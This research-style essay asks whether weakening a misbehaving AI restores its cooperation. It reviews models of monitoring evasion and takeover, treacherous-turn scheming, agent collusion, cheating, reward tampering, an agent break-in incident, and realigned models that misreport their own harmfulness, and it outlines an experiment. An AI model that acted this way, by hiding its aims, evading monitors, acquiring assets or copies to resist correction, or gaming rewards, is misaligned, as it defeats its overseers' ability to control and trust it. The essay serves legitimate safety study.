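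Cooperative AI and humans form one pool of labor, uncooperative AI forms another, and each pool reproduces itself. The cooperative pool also produces some uncooperative AI by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, but the reverse doesn't happen. Cooperative AI and humans build monitoring tools to detect misbehavior so that developers can fix it. Uncooperative AI works on evasion, and AI systems become harder to observe as they grow more complex, even if none tries to hide. More uncooperative labor therefore means more evasion and less monitoring, so developers detect a smaller share of the misbehavior and more of it survives into the next generation.

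EleutherAI estimated the starting values partly from published audits and partly by judgment.

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share today | 5% | 2.5% observed, assuming that monitors see half |
| Leakage | 6.2% of cooperative output | Calculated on the assumption that today's share is steady |
| Misbehavior detected | 50% | Indirect evidence, with a range of 30–90% |
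| Detected misbehavior that is fixed | 56% | Repeated audits of Anthropic's models |
| Uncooperative AI's rate of reproduction, relative to cooperative AI's | 1 | A starting assumption |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 | Judgment, with no strong reason for this figure |

On the central path, the uncooperative share rises from 5 percent and settles at about 25 percent. One round of production at that level leaves the share roughly unchanged. Out of 100 units of output, the uncooperative pool reproduces its 25, and leakage from the other 75 adds 4.7, for a total of 29.7. Monitors now detect only about 34 percent of misbehavior, and fixes stop 19 percent of all misbehavior, leaving 24.1 units. Some of the intercepted work is thrown away, so total output is 96.1 units instead of 100, and 24.1 is 25 percent of 96.1.

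The path has no single moment at which humans hand over control. AI labor overtakes human labor after about a year, and nothing special happens then. From that point, the uncooperative share takes about 1.4 years to pass EleutherAI's high-risk threshold of 10 percent and more than five years to pass 20 percent. Many of the simulations with other parameter values fail faster. Of those that end above 20 percent, a quarter pass that level within about five months of AI labor overtaking human labor.

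EleutherAI calls failure "generally smooth", but notes that this follows from holding the parameters constant, and that a sudden jump in leakage would cause an abrupt failure. After such a jump, observed misbehavior would rise before it fell, because new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding. Slow failures are harder to recognize. For every sampled path that ends well, EleutherAI found one that ends badly but whose observed misbehavior stays within two percentage points of the good path's.

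### Two stable outcomes that the post does not mention

This model can get stuck only if it has two stable outcomes for the same parameters, and the post does not specify whether it does. Its introduction warns of a "stable loss of control" if oversight falls behind, but according to its analysis, changing the initial uncooperative share does not alter the long-run path.

At the central values, the published equations have two stable outcomes in the long run, when human labor has become negligible. These are the 25 percent state and complete takeover, where all AI labor is uncooperative. The border between them is at about 93 percent, so any realistic starting share leads to the 25 percent state. This reconciles the analysis with the introduction, at least in theory.

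The border moves quickly if uncooperative AI reproduces slightly better than cooperative AI.

| Relative reproduction rate | Lower stable share | Border |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25% | 93% |
| 1.03 | 35% | 61% |
| 1.04 | none | none |

The lower state and the border meet in a fold at a rate of about 1.038. This agrees with the companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, which reports that a 3 to 4 percent rise in self-propagation tips the system into full takeover. The takeover state becomes unstable only when the rate falls below about 0.993, so the equations have a hysteresis loop between those two values. Raising leakage from 6.2 to about 8 percent would also remove the lower state.

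Failure can be smooth even when the system has a fold bifurcation. Each path changes gradually over time, but two paths with almost identical parameters can settle at 45 and 100 percent.

This loop is a property of the equations and only weak evidence about the world. EleutherAI considers its model valid only while the cooperative labor pool is much larger than the uncooperative one, and attaches no meaning to the difference between a high uncooperative share and full takeover. The takeover state is also barely stable. At the central parameter values, a small remnant of cooperative labor reproduces at 99.4 percent of the rate it needs to hold its share. Tripling the monitoring effort raises this to about 111 percent, and cooperation would slowly return. But the model assumes the remnant can work undisturbed. EleutherAI says a large uncooperative pool could attack the cooperative one, which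 would make a return much harder.

### Does slowing down help?

Slower growth in AI labor does not by itself change the outcome, because the system follows the same path over more calendar time. The model measures time in doublings of AI labor, and an appendix shows that the speed of growth cancels out of the equations.

Slowing down helps if detection and repair continue at their old calendar pace, because developers then fix more problems per doubling. EleutherAI applies this to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which an AI company loses control of its systems and, in one ending, slows down to regain it. EleutherAI sets leakage at 90 percent to represent this scenario. Keeping the uncooperative share to just over 10 percent then takes about 30 times as much monitoring and fixing per doubling. The scenario's slowdown provides a factor of about 10, and a tenfold rise in safety spending provides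 a further factor of about 3 if monitoring and fixing increase with the square root of spending. EleutherAI calls these estimates rough.

This calculation gives the effort needed to stay on a good path, but not the effort needed to return to one. The companion post makes the same distinction and argues that keeping AI labor mostly cooperative is more achievable than getting there from a bad start, because monitoring tools are reliable only while most of the labor that builds them is cooperative.

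On the central path, tripling monitoring brings the long-run share just below 10 percent. Achieving the same reduction through faster repair requires a repair rate about six times as high. Even very fast repair leaves the share at about 8 percent, because developers can fix only what they have found.

The objection about potentials does not apply to this model, because its equations do not need one. The model also does more than restate the jump, because the fold follows from feedbacks that EleutherAI wrote down for other reasons. Its weak point is measurement, as it was for the model of Gartree prison. It uses audit results on deception and sabotage as a proxy for misbehavior that propagates itself, but EleutherAI says that most of today's misbehavior does not. If only a tenth of misbehavior propagated itself, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5 percent.

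The model predicted that newer audits would find more misbehavior in unchanged older AI models, and Anthropic's published results tend to show this, but almost any improvement in auditing would have the same effect. The companion post puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions because they depend strongly on leakage and self-propagation, which nobody has measured well. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a simplified guide, presents the 25 percent figure more prominently than these doubts.

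### Overseers who lose their skills or their legal support

EleutherAI holds human labor constant and does not model people losing skill. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) make human skill the state variable and AI capability the control parameter. In their model, people practice only the tasks they do not delegate, and they forget what they do not practice. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The model has two stable states, full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation. Park and colleagues conclude that removing the AI would not restore lost skill on any practical time scale.

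That conclusion depends on what "removing" means. In the equations, complete delegation is stable even when AI capability is zero, because social pressure keeps people delegating. If people stopped delegating, skill would grow from zero to half its maximum in a time of about 4.6/α, where α is the learning rate. Park and colleagues give a time scale of about 100/α, because they use the initial speed of relearning and ignore its acceleration.

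The model's threshold is an AI about 85 percent as capable as a human expert. This figure comes from simulations with random fluctuations, which push people out of the old state before it disappears at 100 percent. The model was fitted to mathematics scores from 15 countries over a period when internet use was rising. Because use was rising, the data can test the decline but not the predicted failure to recover.

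Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that law can also lock in weak oversight. In the model, an AI provider promises to pay a large penalty if its human backup fails. Clients trust the backup only if courts will enforce large penalties, and courts do so only if there is a market for reliable backup to protect. If insurers withdraw for long enough, the promises stop being credible, the market disappears, and courts go back to awarding plain compensation. Restoring insurance does not restore the market, because courts with no market to protect still won't enforce large penalties.

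Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, derives this loop from explicit assumptions about courts and calibrates it on legal sources, but knows of no court that has recognized such an interest in human backup. In the model, the expected time to recover without help falls from about 10³⁵ periods to about 10⁴ when the level of random noise rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Nobody has measured the actual noise level, so these figures are not estimates of how long a real loop would last.

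## Would reducing an AI's capability restore its cooperation?

Weakening an AI is an obvious remedy when it stops cooperating, because a developer can do it much faster than anyone can rebuild lost skills or a lapsed legal market. Suppose an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops when its capability passes a certain level. If its developer then reduces its capability to a level at which it used to cooperate, does it cooperate again?

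In this model, capability is the control parameter and the AI's conduct is the state variable. If there is hysteresis, the developer would have to reduce the AI's capability below the level at which it stopped cooperating to restore its cooperation. If no reduction in capability would restore it, only some other remedy could work.

The threshold also depends on how strong the overseers are. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, gives two reasons why an agent might behave differently past a certain level of capability. The agent can take by force what it previously had to trade for, and it can resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. Both abilities depend on how strong everyone else is. If an AI loses a tenth of its capability while its overseers, having come to rely on it, lose a fifth of theirs, it ends up stronger relative to them.

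### Four ways to weaken an AI

Whatever made the AI stop cooperating may have left traces in its weights, in its memory or in the world. Memory here means anything the AI can read about its own past, such as notes and transcripts. The world includes the files, accounts and copies the AI has created and the habits of people who have adapted to it.

| Method | Weights | Memory | World |
|---|---|---|---|
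| Return to an earlier version | Back to the saved ones | Stays unless someone erases it | Unchanged |
| Substitute a smaller model | Different ones | Stays unless someone erases it | Unchanged |
| Remove tools, compute or permissions | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless memory is one of the tools | Unchanged, but harder for the AI to reach |
| Make the model unlearn a skill | Partly altered | Unchanged | Unchanged |

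Returning to an earlier version undoes whatever training did after the developer saved it, so the choice of version matters. A language model usually learns first from a large body of text, which produces a base model, and then from further training that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a model fine-tuned on insecure code with its aligned predecessor and with the base model. The base model and the misaligned model both gave harmful text a much higher probability than the aligned model did. The paper concluded that the fine-tuning had weakened alignment more than it had taught new misbehavior. A developer who went back as far as the base model would therefore get a less capable model that behaves much like the one it replaced.

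A smaller model may never have had the training that caused the problem, unless the developer trained it on the larger model's output. But if it takes over the larger model's work, it may also take over its notes and transcripts. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes tests of this risk in a simulated stock-trading job, where agents can drift from their original goal. Recent models mostly kept to their goal, even under adversarial pressure. But when they continued from a weaker agent's transcript, they often drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. These tests replaced a weaker agent with a stronger one, while a worried developer would do the reverse. Still, the results give no reason to expect a smaller model to be less influenced by a bad transcript, and earlier models were more prone to drift even without one.

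Removing tools, compute or permissions can be done quickly and undone easily. It changes what the AI can do but not its weights, so it can affect the AI's conduct only by changing its opportunities or how much it can reason about them.

Unlearning means training a model until it no longer shows some knowledge or skill, but the model may still have it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which unlearned models revealed what they had supposedly forgotten when someone rephrased a question, translated it or added a prompt to get around safeguards. A developer may therefore believe an AI is below the threshold when it is still above it.

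Unlearning can also damage a model's abilities. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They then tried gradient ascent, an unlearning method that makes chosen responses less likely. In GPT-OSS-20B, the cheating rate fell only from 70 to 45 percent. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, it fell from 72 percent to under 1 percent, but only because the model had largely stopped working on hinted questions, of which it now answered fewer than 1 percent correctly.

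Unlearning can also have side effects on a model's behavior in other areas. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers made models unlearn their refusals on one topic, and misalignment spread to other topics. Adding training examples from the affected areas largely repaired this. The models unlearned a habit of refusing rather than a skill, so the result does not show that unlearning a skill would make a model less cooperative, but it is a reason to check.

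None of the four methods undoes the changes an AI has already made. During the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the research nonprofit METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Weakening the agents afterward would not have removed any of those messages or files. People's adaptations take longer to reverse than files take to delete. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change an AI within days, while skills, routines and laws take weeks to years to follow. In one of their scenarios, radiologists who work with a diagnostic AI gradually lose the ability to read scans without it. If their hospital switched to a weaker AI, they would still lack that ability.

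### Three kinds of agent

Whether reducing an AI's capability restores its cooperation depends on why it stopped cooperating. In a simple model, capability c ranges from 0 to 100, and an uncooperative act has a c percent chance of succeeding. Success is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth nothing, and cooperating is worth 30, so the AI acts uncooperatively when c is above 30.

| What changed while the AI was uncooperative | Stops cooperating above c = | Cooperates again below c = |
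|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Its overseers made cooperating worth only 15 | 30 | 15 |
| It gained assets worth 15 points of capability | 30 | 15 |
| Both of the above | 30 | never |
| Training tripled the value it places on the gain | 30 | 10 |

An AI that weighs only its present prospects starts cooperating again at the same threshold where it stopped, as does any agent whose choices don't depend on its past and that loses nothing by switching. All four methods would work on such an AI if they actually bring c below 30.

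The AI's prospects may have changed, though, because its overseers remember what it did. If they now plan to retire it, cooperating is worth less, and it has less to lose by trying again. Treating the weakened AI well would fix this, but expecting such treatment would make the first attempt more tempting. The AI in the table expected to get nothing if it failed, and its first threshold was 30. Had it expected to be left with 15, an attempt would have been worth 15 + 0.85c, and the threshold would have been about 18.

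An AI with assets returns to cooperation only at a lower capability than one without them, or never returns. Some assets work without much skill from their owner, such as money, an agreement with another agent or access to someone's account. These add to the AI's chance of success even when it is weak, and if they add 30 points or more, no reduction in c restores cooperation. A tool that only multiplies the AI's own ability is less of a problem. If it doubles the chance of success, the AI returns when c falls below 15. A more powerful tool lowers this threshold but never removes it, because an AI with no ability of its own would still have no chance of success.

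An AI that has not returned to cooperation may still do so later. Suppose its assets are worth 40 points and lose half their value every month, and the developer keeps c at 15. The AI returns to cooperation after about six weeks. Confiscating the assets would restore cooperation at once. A developer who finds that a weakened AI still misbehaves should therefore look for what it has gained before weakening it again. The worst case is a copy running on a computer the developer does not control, since weakening the original does not affect the copy. If other agents stopped cooperating as well, they may keep one another from cooperating, as the learning players did, even after one of them is weaker.

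If training changed an AI's disposition, whether it cooperates again depends on its weights. An AI rewarded for results may learn that cheating is rewarded, so the same training can raise its capability and change its aims. In the last row of the table, removing tools until c is 20 does not restore cooperation, but restoring the weights from before the change returns the threshold to 30. If the new disposition is a habit and the AI does not weigh its chances, c may not matter at all.

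The retraining experiments give no simple rule for which models will recover. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers misaligned and then realigned three sizes of a model. The two smaller versions did not fully recover. After realignment they described themselves as less harmful and expressed fewer harmful intentions, but their measured harmfulness remained higher than their self-descriptions suggested. A developer who switched to a smaller model and asked it how it was behaving could get a falsely reassuring answer.

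### A reward removed, with the history kept

The best evidence on what keeps misbehavior going comes from an experiment that removed a reward instead of a capability. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had two language-model agents check Python functions for bugs and then accept or reject each other's work. A rule allowed an agent to accept only if it had received the other's complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, and the channel between the agents carried 200-character messages, so the rule always required them to reject. But correct verdicts earned points, so accepting usually scored higher. Cahyono counted mutual acceptance as collusion.

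Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it several times, each time with one thing changed. Every branch therefore had the same past, which makes the comparison much cleaner than starting new pairs would. Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models, GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

| Change made to the saved pair | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
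|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted. Pairs that never had a reward did not collude, so the agents' behavior without a reward depended on their past. Deleting only part of the memory, such as the chat or the private reflections, usually did not end the collusion.

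This comes close to hysteresis, but each branch ran for only five episodes after the change, too few to show whether the behavior had settled or was slowly fading. In a pilot where GPT-6-Luna remembered only its latest episodes, collusion lasted as long as rewarded episodes were still in memory. The collusion was also a mild form of misbehavior, since the agents were waiving a rule they could not follow and still get any work approved.

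This result puts these agents in the second group, with a record in place of assets. Removing their tools or compute but leaving the record would probably not have stopped them from colluding. Replacing an agent helped only partly. Once the reward had stopped, a new partner never accepted unverified work, even though it could read the remaining colluder's messages. While the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. The trading agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* adopted a predecessor's behavior when given its transcript as their own history, whereas these newcomers did not adopt it from conversation alone. A replacement should therefore start without its predecessor's records.

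Cahyono found one other change that ended the collusion, which was to make the agents more capable by letting the channel carry complete logs. Colluding agents with their memories intact then accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces of work. They had broken the rule because they could not follow it, and a weaker agent would have been no more able to follow it.

Restoring an ability may also help with emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B also damaged narrow abilities, such as recognizing its own text, and that training that ability back reduced the misalignment. The researchers suggest that restoring a lost capability is necessary for the reversal. Their evidence is uneven, because practice at counting words largely reversed the misalignment in a case where that skill had suffered only slightly.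 They suppose that the practice restored other abilities too, but that could explain almost any result. Anyone who expects misbehavior to shrink as ability shrinks still has to account for these cases.

### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. People watching the AI would learn from experience that smarter systems are safer, but this would hold only up to a point, because "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous."

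*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that an AI would defeat its own purpose by revealing misaligned goals while people still controlled its deployment, modification and shutdown. An AI that hides its goals for this reason belongs to the first of the three groups, since it weighs its present prospects. If its developers weaken it, it goes back to cooperating at the same threshold where it stopped. This is the cleanest reversal in the analysis, but this AI also deserves the least trust, because it behaved well earlier only out of prudence.

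The AI's renewed cooperation is also almost no evidence that it is honest. Suppose its developers initially think there is a 10 percent chance that it is a schemer, cooperating only out of prudence. When strong, a schemer would misbehave 90 percent of the time, and an honest AI would do something that looks the same by mistake 5 percent of the time. If the AI misbehaves when strong, the chance that it is a schemer rises to two-thirds (0.09 out of 0.135). The developers then weaken it, and it completes a thousand tasks without fault. The chance is still two-thirds, because a weakened schemer would have completed them too. Only evidence that differs between schemers and honest AIs could change this estimate, such as how the AI behaves when it believes it is strong again, or an inspection of its internal workings that it cannot fake.

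In Bostrom's story, the AI strikes when nobody can stop it, so nobody can weaken it then either. Developers can weaken only the schemers that moved too soon. An AI that remembers the failure has learned that its chances were worse than it thought, and it would wait longer next time. If it first misbehaved at c = 30 and now waits until c = 50, it will cooperate over a wider range than before, and the correction will look like a success to its developers. Erasing its memory would bring back the old threshold, which is safer only because the problem would appear earlier.

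An AI that expects to be weakened has a reason to prepare, either by acquiring assets that would survive the weakening or by acting before it happens. With such preparation, an AI that would have resumed cooperating at the capability level where it stopped does so only at a lower level, or never.

Bostrom also describes cases that make good behavior after an intervention harder to interpret. An AI might not mind being shut down if it expects its makers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way meant to give the engineers who examine it false confidence in their next design.

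A treacherous turn may also be unplanned. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy and pleases him in ordinary ways until it is clever enough to think of putting electrodes in his brain. The effect of weakening this AI depends on whether it keeps the idea, because discovering a plan usually takes more ability than carrying it out. If the AI needs a capability of 60 to think of the electrodes and 40 to implant them, and has written the plan down, it stays dangerous until its capability falls below 40. Between 40 and 60, its behavior depends on whether its capability has ever reached 60. This dependence on the past creates a hysteresis loop, which can be removed by erasing the notes.

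It is unclear how likely any of this is. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on hidden behaviors in AI, describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn by trial-and-error training in simple environments that rewarded one. The training never produced one, although the team could easily plant the behavior by poisoning the data or having the agent imitate examples. The agents were far simpler than current language models, so this is weak evidence either way.

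### Does drift make an AI harder to correct?

An agent on a long task may depart from its instructions gradually, without anyone noticing a threshold. One argument for acting early is that such drift becomes harder to correct the longer it lasts. The agent's notes reflect its new way of working, and it and other agents later read them as precedent. A developer may also train the next model on the transcripts, which moves the drift from memory into weights. If drifted agents help check one another's work, fewer reliable checkers remain, a feedback that EleutherAI's model includes. A reduction in capability that would have restored cooperation in the first week may therefore no longer be enough by the tenth.

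The argument claims both that drift leaves more to correct and that it makes each agent harder to correct. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. If every drifted agent passes its records to two new agents each day, and those agents drift too, one drifted agent becomes 243 after five days. The trading results show that transcripts can spread drift in this way, at least in some families of models.

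The evidence that an AI's misbehavior becomes harder to correct once it starts is mixed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment that trained language models in a series of environments, each easier to exploit than the last. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to. Neither retraining them to stop exploiting the environments nor training them to be harmless removed the behavior entirely. However, it occurred in under 1 percent of cases in new environments, and the review notes that this kind of training may not arise naturally.

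Correction may also fail to last. He et al. used ordinary fine-tuning to cut the cheating rate of GPT-OSS-20B to 6 percent. They then trained it on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating, and the rate rose to 11 percent. A developer who weakens an AI, corrects it and then restores its abilities could therefore undo part of the correction. But even after the increase, the model cheated less than it had before anyone taught it to cheat, when it followed planted hints 26 percent of the time. In Qwen3-4B the same training hardly changed the rate, and misalignment caused by insecure code did not return either. A method that also trained the model to recover from half-finished cheating answers kept the rate in GPT-OSS-20B to 4 percent.

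*Emergent Alignment* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against the claim. The researchers looked for a point of no return by taking copies of a model at successive stages of misalignment and realigning each with a method in which the model judges its own conduct against ethical rules. Every copy returned to alignment. If misalignment made correction steadily harder, the later copies should have been less responsive to the method. The researchers caution that they tested only one scenario. The test may also have missed traces like those Dubiński and colleagues found with their coding template.

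Wiping the agents' memories ended their collusion in every case, which is further evidence that drift held only in memory is shallow. The case against the drift argument is therefore strong for a single agent whose weights have not changed, but much weaker for a large group of agents with shared records, where it is hard to find every trace.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

No published experiment appears to have lowered a model's capability after it began to misbehave and then checked whether it cooperated. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest, comparing three Qwen models with extended reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, their scores for misaligned motives such as power-seeking and favoring AI over people were 18 to 33 percent higher. In one model the score rose from 0.29 to 0.39.

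Switching off reasoning reduces a model's capability without changing its weights, so the result suggests that weakening might help somewhat. But the models started afresh in each setting, so the comparison gives only two points on the path of rising capability. It doesn't show whether a model that had already stopped cooperating would resume if it were weakened. The motive score without reasoning was also well above zero. Among the most capable models, risk no longer rose steadily with capability, which suggests that something other than ability accounts for much of the difference between them.

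Huang and colleagues consider direct capability reduction impractical because the dangerous abilities are hard to separate from the useful ones. Instead, they fine-tuned one model against its worst motives, which cut its failure rate in simulated dangerous scenarios from 32 to 25 percent with little loss of general performance. Their objection to reducing capability is sensible against a permanent reduction but weaker against a temporary one after an incident, because the loss of usefulness would also be temporary.

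A test could combine this switch with Cahyono's saved histories. The experimenter would put a model in a simulated company with files, accounts and other agents, and give it tasks with a profitable way of breaking instructions that only a capable agent can find. Capability would be the amount of reasoning allowed before each action, raised from none to the maximum in small steps, with time for the model's behavior to settle at each step. If the rate of rule-breaking jumped at some step, the experimenter would save the weights, the memory and the simulated company at the maximum, then resume from that moment in several ways.

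| Branch from the saved moment | If only present prospects matter | If assets or records matter | If the weights have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower capability, keep everything | Cooperates | Keeps misbehaving | Keeps misbehaving |
| Lower capability, erase memory, reset the company | Cooperates | Cooperates | Keeps misbehaving |
| Lower capability, restore the old weights, keep the rest | Cooperates | Probably keeps misbehaving | Cooperates |

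The last column applies only if training continues while the model is capable, for example on tasks where cheating earns a higher reward. Without training, the third branch would be the same as the first. A second version of the experiment would therefore include such training and compare it with an equal amount of training on tasks where cheating earns nothing.

Two other groups would serve as controls. Fresh copies that had low capability from the start would show how often a weak model breaks the rules anyway, and saved copies left at full capability would show whether the misbehavior fades without intervention. Telling a 5 percent rate of misbehavior from a 20 percent rate takes about 75 runs in each group, by the usual standards of significance and power.

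The choice of measure matters as much as the branches. Huang and colleagues counted a failure only when an agent completed the harmful task and escaped the monitor. By that measure, a weakened agent would score better just by being less competent. The count should include unsuccessful attempts, and some tasks should be ones that even the weakened model can exploit, so that a lack of opportunity is not mistaken for cooperation.

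Lowering capability would not show whether a treacherous model had changed or was only being prudent, so the experimenter would then raise it again. A model that was only being prudent should misbehave at the old threshold, or at a higher one if it remembers having failed. A model that keeps cooperating all the way up has probably changed, unless it has recognized the experiment. This is a serious possibility, since the models in Huang's study averaged 0.71 out of 1 on tests of whether they understood their situation. The experimenter could compare runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, though a model able to hide its aims might also avoid mentioning the test.
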